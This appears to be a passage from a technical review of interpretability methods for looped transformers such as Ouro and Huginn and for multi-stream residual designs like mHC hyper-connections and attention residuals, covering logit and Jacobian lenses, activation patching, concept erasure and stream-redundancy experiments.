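Ouro runs each layer four times for every token. Blayney and colleagues call each run of a layer a virtual layer. By this count, Ouro-2.6B has 192 virtual layers, and Huginn with 16 recurrences has 2 + 4 · 16 + 2 = 68.

Standard recording code attaches a hook, a function that runs whenever a layer produces an output, and saves the output under the layer's name. In a looped model, each pass overwrites the output saved from the one before, so only the last pass is kept, and no error message appears. A hook that patches the output changes it on every pass unless the code counts passes.

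In *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*, Wang and Reid solve this by unrolling the loops, so that each run of a layer becomes a separate virtual layer with its own hook. They also list other silent errors, such as setting the wrong step count in Huginn. Its code turns off gradients for some recurrences, and the wrong count makes every derivative through the loop exactly zero. The random starting state must also be the same in every run, or the average will mix different computations. To catch such errors, they check that each pass gives different activations and that the last virtual layer reproduces the model's logits.

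Whether a result from one pass applies to the others depends on what the researcher measures. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska et al., 2026) compared where attention heads attend in each pass of eight looped models. On a scale where 0 means a head's role stays fixed and 1 means it changes as much as two heads differ from each other, the values ranged from 0.02 to 0.44. The comparison covered only the last layer of each loop. So a head's label seems to carry over between passes, but its effect on the output may not. In Ouro, the average derivatives of the final state with respect to the same layer in different loops were no more alike than those for any two virtual layers.

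### Two lenses that disagree on Huginn

Developers hope that looped models can reason internally, working out intermediate results without writing them down. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for this in Huginn, using arithmetic questions such as (9 + 8) * 2 and a prompt that told the model to give only the final answer. They ran 16 recurrences and read the states with the ordinary logit lens and with the coda lens, which first runs the state through the model's closing block.

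The two lenses gave almost opposite results. The table shows some of each lens's top tokens for the same states at the last recurrence.

| Core layer | Logit lens | Coda lens |
|---|---|---|
| First | "5", "3", "1" | "answer", "clarification" |
| Fourth | "unity", "friendships", "impulse" | "6", "5", "1" |

With the logit lens, many of the top tokens were numbers at the first three core layers, but almost none were at the fourth. With the coda lens, nearly all were numbers at the fourth layer and almost none were at the first two. The coda lens gives this result because the coda received only the fourth layer's output during training. Lu and colleagues suggest that the fourth layer's output looks different because it has to serve both the coda and the next pass through the core.

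Wang and Reid also applied the logit lens to Huginn, but found that it worked best at the last core layer of each recurrence, while Lu and colleagues found the third core layer, one layer earlier, the most readable. The results may differ because the studies used different texts. Lu and colleagues applied the lens only at the end of arithmetic questions, while Wang and Reid averaged over whole chat transcripts. A numbering error of one layer in either study would also explain the disagreement. Running both sets of code on the same prompt would settle this.

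To test for hidden reasoning, Lu and colleagues took 67 questions that Huginn answered correctly and compared the ranks of the intermediate and final results. On 2 * 3 + 1, for example, a model that works step by step should favor 6 before 7. Instead, both results rose quickly in rank in the first few recurrences, with the final one ahead. On GSM8K, a set of school math problems, increasing the recurrences from 4 to 32 raised accuracy without written reasoning only from 3.1% to 4.9%. Accuracy was 24.9% when the model could write out its steps.

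Lu and colleagues find little evidence of interpretable hidden reasoning but don't rule it out. They are right to be cautious, because both lenses can only find intermediate results that are already close to an output token. Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Loop*, trained small looped models on a task where every intermediate step is known. Each model reads a shuffled list of links between 16 nodes and must name the node a given number of steps from the start.

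In a model that ran four layers eight times, linear probes found the successive nodes a few layers apart, although training never rewarded the model for intermediate nodes. Patching between loops confirmed that the model used them. In an ordinary 32-layer model that solved the task, probes found no node beyond the start until layer 26, then all of them by layer 30. Looped models can therefore compute step by step, but these were tiny models trained only on this task. Probing Huginn's arithmetic in the same way would be a better test than either lens.

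### Jacobian lenses that stop at the loop boundary

Wang and Reid fitted Jacobian lenses to Ouro-2.6B, Huginn and Qwen3.6-27B. A Jacobian lens maps a state to a later one using the average derivative of the later state with respect to the earlier one. Qwen has no loops, but it has 64 layers, close to Huginn's 68 virtual layers. They used the same 1,000 prompts for all three models.

They first aimed each lens at the model's final state, as in ordinary transformers. On Ouro, the final-state lens returned punctuation throughout the first three loops. Lenses aimed at the end of each loop showed relevant concepts from loop 2 onwards, so the model does meaningful work before the last loop.

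Their main example is a riddle about the currency of the country shaped like a boot. The prompt never mentions Italy, but the model needs the concept to answer. Wang and Reid took states they knew contained "Italy", carried them forward with the average derivative, and checked whether the concept was still readable.

| Path | Virtual layers crossed | Cosine with the actual later state | "Italy" still readable |
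|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, middle layers to the lens's target | 39 | 0.19 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of a loop to its end | 11–23 | 0.3–0.5 | yes |
| Ouro, middle of loop 2 to middle of loop 3 | 32–60 | 0.31–0.45 | no |

The Qwen map crosses a similar number of layers and matches the later state less well overall, yet it still carries the concept, so distance alone can't explain the failure. Wang and Reid attribute the failure to Ouro's training, which requires each loop to end in a state that the unembedding can read. The next loop then converts that state back into a form suited to further computation, and an average derivative can't capture this conversion.

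The logit lens provides good evidence for the conversion. At the end of loop 3, its top token matches the model's final prediction 92% of the time. One layer before the end of loop 4, 47 virtual layers later, it matches only 71% of the time. Blayney and colleagues found a similar pattern in the smaller Ouro model, where the logit lens's accuracy falls in the early layers of later loops and then recovers.

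Wang and Reid show that the average linear map loses the concept, but this does not establish their claim that the loop boundary destroys it. When each loop has its own lens, "Italy" is readable again in loops 3 and 4, although they report this test for only one riddle. The norm at the loop boundary is unlikely to be the whole cause, because Huginn also normalizes its state after every recurrence and its concepts remain readable throughout.

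Fitting a separate lens to the end of each loop fixes this problem. For the riddle, these lenses show only literal words such as "boots" and "footwear" in loop 1, then "Italy" in loop 2. For an easier question, about the capital of the country with the Eiffel Tower, "Paris" already ranks first at the end of loop 1. The answer to 47 + 38 settles only in loop 4.

Huginn needs more lenses because each one works only for the one or two recurrences before its target. For a question about the capital of the country famous for sushi, a lens aimed at recurrence 4 showed "Tokyo" at recurrences 2 and 3, and a lens aimed at recurrence 12 showed it at recurrences 10 and 11. When Wang and Reid fitted a lens to every recurrence, concepts plateaued with depth. With only four lenses, concepts had seemed to accumulate because the later states happened to be closer to their lens's target.

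Fitting all these lenses separately may be unnecessary. Two Huginn lenses fitted to different recurrences had a cosine similarity of 0.9991 when they covered the same distance to their targets, so one can replace the other. In Ouro, the corresponding average was 0.885. In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), probes trained on loop 2 or 3 to rank answers by quality worked equally well on loop 4. A readout can therefore apply to several loops even when no linear map carries a state from one loop to the next.

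### Does Huginn store the answer?

Huginn's answer depends on the vectors e that the core receives at every recurrence, even though the state seems to store "Tokyo", which stays readable through all the later recurrences. When Wang and Reid reduced e to a quarter of its size or less and left the state alone, none of eight prompts kept its original answer, even if the change affected only the last four of 16 recurrences.

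That result could mean that the core breaks down on inputs unlike those in its training. A second test avoids this problem by replacing e with the vectors of another prompt that differs in one word. The model switched to the new prompt's answer in all 30 cases, even when the change came after recurrence 12. The old answer faded within about two recurrences. Huginn evidently recomputes the answer from the text at each recurrence rather than relying on a stored copy.

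This breaks the assumption that one vector per position holds the whole state. A patch that replaces Huginn's entire recurrent state leaves e unchanged, so e can restore information from the original text. Olszowiec and colleagues showed this effect by adding noise to the starting state at the last position of the prompt. Noise with 50 times the norm of that state left Huginn's answers largely intact, while noise with only four times the norm reduced Ouro's output to broken or unrelated text.

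### Reading a null result

Wang and Reid also changed concepts inside the models. In one experiment, they replaced the lens direction of a concept the model was using with that of another concept, then counted how often the answer changed to match the new concept. Each row of the table covers 192 trials.

| Model | Where the swap applied | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | layers 24–48 | 42% |
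| Ouro-2.6B | loops 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
| Ouro-2.6B | loop 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro-2.6B | loop 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro-2.6B | loop 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | last three lens windows | 13% |
| Huginn | last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | second-to-last window only | 3% |

A lens window is the range of recurrences that one of Huginn's lenses can read. Huginn's scores are low partly because it answered only 44% of the questions correctly even without a swap.

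In Ouro, swaps worked best when they covered all the remaining loops. In failed trials with a swap in loop 2 only, the new answer reached a median rank of 7 at the end of that loop, then fell to 44 by loop 4, while the original returned to first place. Swaps in loop 4 alone failed because the original answer already ranked first when the loop began, and one loop wasn't enough to displace it.

Wang and Reid's results by category show that an edit doesn't always need to span every remaining loop, although they conclude that it does. For countries, a swap in loop 2 alone changed 31 of 48 answers, and a swap in all three loops changed 33. The benefit of swapping in all three loops came from months, where the number of changed answers rose from 0 to 16, and animals, where it rose from 9 to 24.

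Removing concepts gave even clearer null results. Wang and Reid erased either the direction of the concept in the question or the ten lens directions that best described each state. The next table shows how many of the originally correct answers stayed correct.

| Model and place | One direction erased | Ten directions erased |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, layers 24–48 | 26 of 36 | 23 of 36 |
| Ouro, loops 2–4 | 30 of 42 | 0 of 42 |
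| Ouro, loop 2 only | 42 of 42 | 6 of 42 |
| Huginn, all three windows | 17 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| Huginn, last window only | 17 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Huginn, second-to-last window only | 28 of 28 | 27 of 28 |

Erasing ten random directions left 88% to 97% of the answers intact, so the damage didn't come merely from the number of directions.

The ten-direction result shows that Ouro's loop 2 contains information the answer depends on. A researcher who erased only one direction there would see no effect and might conclude that the model doesn't use the concept in that loop. Later loops can restore a single missing direction, but only from what remains in the state, because Ouro never receives the text again.

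In Huginn, even the wider removal had almost no effect when applied one window earlier. This fits the finding that the core recomputes its content from e, which the removal doesn't change. The earlier state may still have mattered at the time.

A null result from one pass of a looped model is therefore weak evidence that a component or concept doesn't matter. Repeating the edit in all later passes and removing more than one direction makes the test stronger. Checking whether the edit is still visible at the end of the next pass helps distinguish an edit that persisted without affecting the output from one that the model reversed. In a model like Huginn, patching e along with the state would also keep the original information from re-entering through e.

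### Easy decoding and what training fed to the output step

The logit lens works very differently on the three models. Wang and Reid measured how often its top token matched the token the model produced next.

| State | Match |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, layers 8–40 | at most 9% |
| Ouro-2.6B, middle of a loop | 1–7% |
| Ouro-2.6B, loop ends | 64–71% |
| Huginn, core | 15–25% |
| Huginn, after the coda | 63% |

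The logit lens can read Ouro's states exactly where training applied the unembedding. States elsewhere score low but may still hold information that the logit lens misses, as happened in Qwen. While Qwen described a sports match without naming the sport, the Jacobian lens at layer 42 gave "football" a probability of 0.54, but the logit lens showed only fragments of punctuation.

Huginn's core is moderately readable even though its training included no loss at intermediate recurrences. Wang and Reid suggest that randomly varying the number of recurrences had a similar effect to such a loss, because any recurrence could be the last. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since the coda always processed the core's output before the unembedding.

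Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trained looped models of 44 and 129 million parameters with the loss applied either at every loop or only at the last one. The prediction after the first loop was usable only in the models trained with the loss at every loop. The architecture was the same in both cases, so the difference came from training.

This qualifies an argument by Olszowiec and colleagues that reading a looped model at the end of each loop needs no approximation because every loop ends at the same place in the network. Ending at the same place is not enough if training never used the earlier exits. Even Ouro's exits are reliable only within the range of loop counts used in training. Ouro-1.4B was trained with four loops, and running it for six lowered its accuracy at predicting the next token of a math prompt from 0.605 to 0.580.

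Normalization can also make a looped model's prediction appear to settle early. Sharma and Vu's models are pre-norm and have no norm between loops, so the state's length can grow with little effect on the loss. When the models were trained with a loss at every loop, that length reached about 39,000 in the smaller model and 56,000 in the larger. Each new update then barely changed the state's direction, and the prediction hardly changed after the first loop. A penalty on length reduced it to about 20 and made the later loops useful again.

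Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro settles on most answer tokens in the first loop. State length is unlikely to be the cause, because Ouro normalizes its state after every loop.

Differences in decodability can also distort comparisons between models. Wang and Reid asked each model to keep a list of words in mind and counted how many they could read from its states. The average was 2.4 for Ouro, 1.8 for Huginn and 0.7 for Qwen, although Qwen is by far the largest. A different readout of the same kind of states raised the averages to 4.9, 3.6 and 2.0. The counts evidently depend on the readout, so they can't be taken as measures of the models' memory.

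In the last experiment, Wang and Reid inserted a concept that the model was not already using and asked the model what it was thinking of. Ouro ranked the concept first in 31% of trials, while Huginn and Qwen never ranked it close to first. Wang and Reid link Ouro's success to its being trained with a loss at every loop. But Ouro differs from the other two models in many ways. Gurnee and colleagues had also found that Claude could report inserted concepts, and there is no indication that Anthropic trained it with such a loss. Repeating the test on Sharma and Vu's two kinds of models would isolate the effect of the loss, if models that small can do the task.

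## Several parallel residual streams: hyper-connections

Huginn keeps its text vectors separate from its recurrent state, so no single vector holds everything at a position. Hyper-connections, introduced in 2024, split the residual stream itself into several vectors per token, usually four. A researcher using a tool that requires one vector then has to choose among several candidates, and the choice can change the result.

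### How the streams interact

The state at each position is a matrix X with one row per stream. All rows start as copies of the token's embedding, and each attention or MLP block F then updates them:

X ← M · X + q · F(p · X)

The read weights p combine the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which the block processes as usual. The write weights q determine how much of the block's output each stream receives, and the mixing matrix M moves content between streams.

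Over many layers, the mixing matrices multiply together. *mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that this product could amplify a signal about 3,000 times in a 27-billion-parameter model, and that training became unstable. The paper's manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC) prevent this by requiring the entries of M to be non-negative and each row and column to sum to 1. DeepSeek's V4 models use mHC and compute p, q and M for every token from its current state (*DeepSeek-V4*, 2026).

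The writes still add up, but only after the model has run. Each write reaches the end multiplied by its own write weights and by every later mixing matrix, so an analyst has to record all of them. The total of the streams, s, is simpler. Because the columns of M sum to 1, mixing doesn't change the total, and only the blocks do:

s ← s + (q₁ + … + q_n) · F(p · X)

The total is therefore a plain additive stream if the analyst multiplies each block's output by the sum of its write weights. In DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which has four streams, that sum can range from 0 to 8. Using the raw outputs would cause the same kind of error as on OLMo 3. The columns sum to 1 only approximately, because the algorithm that enforces the rule stops after 20 rounds and adjusts the rows last.

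### Which vector is the residual stream?

Suppose a model has two streams, both starting at (3, 0). The first block outputs (0, 4) and writes it to the streams with weights 1 and 0.5, which gives (3, 4) and (3, 2). At the next block, M replaces each stream with three quarters of itself plus a quarter of the other, and the block then adds (2, 0) to the second stream only. The streams end at (3, 3.5) and (5, 2.5).

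With the unembedding columns (1, 0) for token A and (0, 1) for token B, the logit lens ranks B first on the first stream, but A first on the second stream and on the total, (8, 6). A further block with read weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would receive (3.2, 3.4), for which the lens ranks B first.

| Vector | Main use | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| one stream | following what that stream carries | leaves out the other streams |
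| total of the streams | lenses and direct attribution | hides differences between streams |
| weighted sum that a block reads | finding what that block can use | changes from block to block |
| all streams together | probes and complete patches | too wide for the unembedding |

If the model sums its streams before the final norm, that sum is the natural input to a logit lens. When a probe finds nothing in one stream, the information may still be in another. Patching one stream leaves the others unchanged, so a small effect doesn't show that the information is missing at that depth.

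Realmbird's LessWrong post *mhc interp 1 previous token heads become attention sinks* applies the logit lens to single streams and to their sums. It compares a 781-million-parameter mHC model with an ordinary model and with mHC-lite, which enforces the same rule on M by a different method. On one prompt, most of the mHC model's streams gave the same top token at the last layer, while the mHC-lite streams gave "sofa", "floor" and "end". This is weak evidence, since it comes from a single prompt, that the way a model computes M may affect whether one stream can represent the others.

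The lens reached 90% of its final accuracy by layer 22 in the mHC model, layer 31 in the ordinary model and layer 35 in mHC-lite. One multi-stream model reached this threshold earlier than the ordinary model and the other reached it later, so these results don't suggest that multiple streams in general make predictions readable earlier.

Realmbird also looked for heads that attend to the previous token. In the mHC model, the heads that ablation picked out looked like attention sinks, so the usual search by attention pattern missed them. But the test sentence was "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to Mary", an IOI sentence whose answer depends on many kinds of heads, so the ablations may have found heads with other functions.

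### Removing two streams and restoring one

For *Ablate and Rescue* (2026), Peng, Rai and colleagues trained and released another mHC model, with 781 million parameters and four streams. They compared the streams with centered kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of vectors place the same tokens close together. In the middle layers, stream 0 was similar to stream 2, and stream 1 to stream 3. This pairing was fully formed by layer 12 and became less distinct towards the output.

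For activation patching, they ran the model on two prompts that differed by one word and copied a single stream's state at one layer from one run into the other. Patching streams 0 and 2 changed the prediction more than patching streams 1 and 3, and patching stream 2 still had a strong effect well into the middle layers.

They measured this effect as the KL divergence between the predictions before and after the patch. Too few factual prompts passed their knowledge check for the usual test, only 65 of 21,919 (0.3%). The patching results therefore show which streams affect the output, but not where the model stores or retrieves facts.

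The main experiment sets two streams to zero at one layer, then repeats the run with one of them restored. If i is the restored stream and j the one still missing,

recovery(i) = 1 − KL(j removed) / KL(both removed)

A recovery of 80% means that removing j alone causes a fifth as much damage as removing both. The table gives averages over the layers.

| Streams removed | Recovery with the first restored | Recovery with the second restored |
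|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 84.4% | 58.7% |
| 0 and 2 | 80.6% | 74.8% |
| 0 and 3 | 71.1% | 66.5% |
| 1 and 2 | 58.5% | 81.1% |
| 1 and 3 | 66.6% | 82.4% |
| 2 and 3 | 72.8% | 71.5% |

Restoring either stream 0 or stream 2 makes up for much of the effect of losing both, which Peng and colleagues interpret as redundancy. Streams 1 and 3 are also similar by CKA, but restoring 3 helps much more than restoring 1. They conclude that similar streams aren't necessarily interchangeable.

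The update equation suggests why. Two streams can hold identical content, but if later blocks read one with a weight of 0.8 and the other with 0.2, losing the first does more damage. CKA ignores these read weights. It also ignores rotation, so two streams could score as identical while pointing in different directions, and neither could replace the other in the weighted sum that a block reads. Comparing the read weights for streams 1 and 3 would show whether they explain the asymmetry in this model.

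Agarwal, Maitri and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections*, give direct evidence that CKA can miss such differences. They trained the streams of a text-search model on two different objectives. In the last layers, the cosine similarity between streams with different objectives fell to about 0.3, while CKA stayed close to 1.

High recovery in both directions is also weaker evidence of redundancy than it seems. If the damage from removing each stream added up, the two recoveries for a pair would total 100%. All six pairs total more, from 138% to 155%, and the two similar pairs have the highest totals. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small change in the logits. If two streams push the logits equally far in the same direction, removing both would do four times as much damage as removing either alone. Each would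 then recover 75%, even though neither repeats what the other adds.

A norm at the start of each block could have a similar effect. If two streams point the same way, removing one mostly shortens the block's input, and the norm undoes the shortening. Removing both streams removes their shared direction from the input.

The experiment also holds p, q and M at their values from the normal run. This isolates the effect of losing what the missing stream carried, but it prevents these weights from changing in ways that could compensate for the loss or make it worse. Repeating the test with recomputed weights would show how much either effect matters.

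### Do other models use all their streams?

The numbering of the streams is arbitrary. Alimaskina, Molodtsov and Beznosikov (2026) point out in *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* that relabeling the streams along with their weights leaves the computation unchanged, so stream 2 in one training run need not correspond to stream 2 in another.

In their own models, which had 120 and 360 million parameters, the blocks read mostly from one stream and wrote mostly to it. Their crosscoder described all four streams with one shared set of features, and from layer 4 onwards, most of those features were strongest in the dominant stream. For such a model, a lens applied to that stream alone might lose little information.

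The same shortcut would fail on the 284-billion-parameter DeepSeek-V4-Flash. *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a typical block uses about two of the four streams, and that the pair changes with depth. Streams 0 and 1 dominate the reads at 32 of the 44 blocks in layers 0 to 21, and streams 2 and 3 dominate at 36 of the 42 blocks in layers 22 to 42. Someone who followed only stream 0 could mistake the change in routing for a loss of information.

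The streams also differ in content, with an average cosine similarity of 0.40 after the first layer. Perplexity rose by less than 3% when Zhao and colleagues kept only the three largest read or write weights for each token, and by 12% to 14% when they kept only two.

Mixing matters mostly in the first half of the network. Replacing M with the identity matrix raised perplexity by 41% in layers 0 to 21 but by only 1.9% in layers 22 to 42. Each stream in the later layers is therefore close to the sum of its own writes, which makes single streams easier to follow.

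### The R-lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The R-lens is a Jacobian lens (J-lens) with altered gradients. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, credits it to Blank and colleagues. Its advantage over the ordinary J-lens was largest on DeepSeek-V4-Flash. There, as on the dense models, erasing a hidden concept's R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than erasing its J-lens or logit lens direction.

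To adapt the lens, the developers treated the mHC weights as constants in the backward pass. The full derivative of the update has additional terms because p, q and M depend on the state. If d marks the change that a small change in the state causes, and F′ is the derivative of the block, freezing the weights drops

dM · X + dq · F(p · X) + q · F′ · (dp · X)

The lens still includes the effect a concept has through the existing routes between streams, but it omits any effect the concept has by changing those routes, for example by making a later block read stream 3 instead of stream 0.

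For M, this loss is probably small. When Zhao and colleagues replaced each mixing matrix in layers 0 to 21 with its average over many tokens, perplexity rose by only 0.2%. They didn't test the read and write weights this way. The same stream usually dominates for most tokens in a text, which suggests that these weights don't vary much either. But a rare change in routing could still matter for a particular concept.

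The R-lens's success on this model doesn't show that freezing the mHC weights helped, because the developers changed other gradients too. DeepSeek-V4-Flash is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many MLPs. According to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the developers also froze the router and quadrupled the gradient through the MLP that every token uses. The J-lens used standard gradients, while this version of the R-lens was chosen because it gave the best readings in a sweep, which may have inflated its lead. Testing a J-lens with only the mHC weights frozen would isolate the effect of freezing them.

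The released lens also has a width of 4,096, the size of one stream and a quarter of the full state. It must therefore read one vector per position, but the model card doesn't specify how the four streams are combined into that vector. Without knowing this, we can't rule out that a concept missing from the lens's readout is still present in the model's state.

### Attention over earlier layers

Developers are already trying other multi-stream designs. Zhao and colleagues mention Tencent's Hy4-preview, which has four streams but fixes M to the identity. Each of its streams should therefore be a plain sum of the writes it receives. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next instead uses gates that depend on the data.

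Attention Residuals, which the Kimi Team introduced, make a bigger change. Each layer chooses how much to take from every earlier layer instead of reading a running sum. With v₀ for the embedding and v_i for the output of layer i, *Depth Memory* (2026) gives the input to layer l as

a_l = Σ α_{l,i} · v_i, for i from 0 to l − 1

The weights α come from a softmax over the earlier layers and sum to 1. The 80-billion-parameter model in *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) uses a lower-overhead version, which sums the outputs within groups of four transformer layers and attends to the group totals.

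No one seems to have published lens or patching results for these models, but the equation shows where existing code would go wrong. Replacing a layer's input in the residual stream of an ordinary transformer affects everything that follows, but replacing a_l here changes only what layer l computes, because later layers build their inputs from the stored outputs. A patch could therefore have almost no effect even if the model relies heavily on the patched information. A complete patch has to replace all the outputs stored so far.

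The logit lens has a related problem. The vector a_l contains the information layer l uses, which may differ from the model's best prediction so far. One might fix this by combining the stored outputs using the weights the model applies just before its final norm, but those weights would need rescaling at layers where some outputs don't exist yet.

Keeping layer outputs separate makes other analyses easier. *Multi-Head Attention Residuals* (2026) explains that a sum keeps early features but gives later layers no way to pick out one layer's output. With separate outputs, a researcher can remove the connection from layer 3 to layer 30 without affecting any other layer's input, as path patching requires.

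The weights α also show which earlier layers each layer reads, but they don't measure how much each earlier layer contributes. The softmax uses normalized copies of the outputs, while the sum uses the originals, so an output's contribution also depends on its length. An output of length 10 with a weight of 0.2 contributes a vector of length 2, while an output of length 1 with a weight of 0.8 contributes one of length 0.8. Multiplying each weight by its output gives the actual contribution.

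The weights may also be too even for any layer to stand out. Luo and Cai (2026), in *Delta Attention Residuals*, report that the largest weight in deeper layers is only about 0.2. They attribute this to attending over accumulated states, which resemble each other, and propose attending over the change each block makes instead. The equation in *Depth Memory* already uses separate layer outputs, so the problem may not affect every version of the design.
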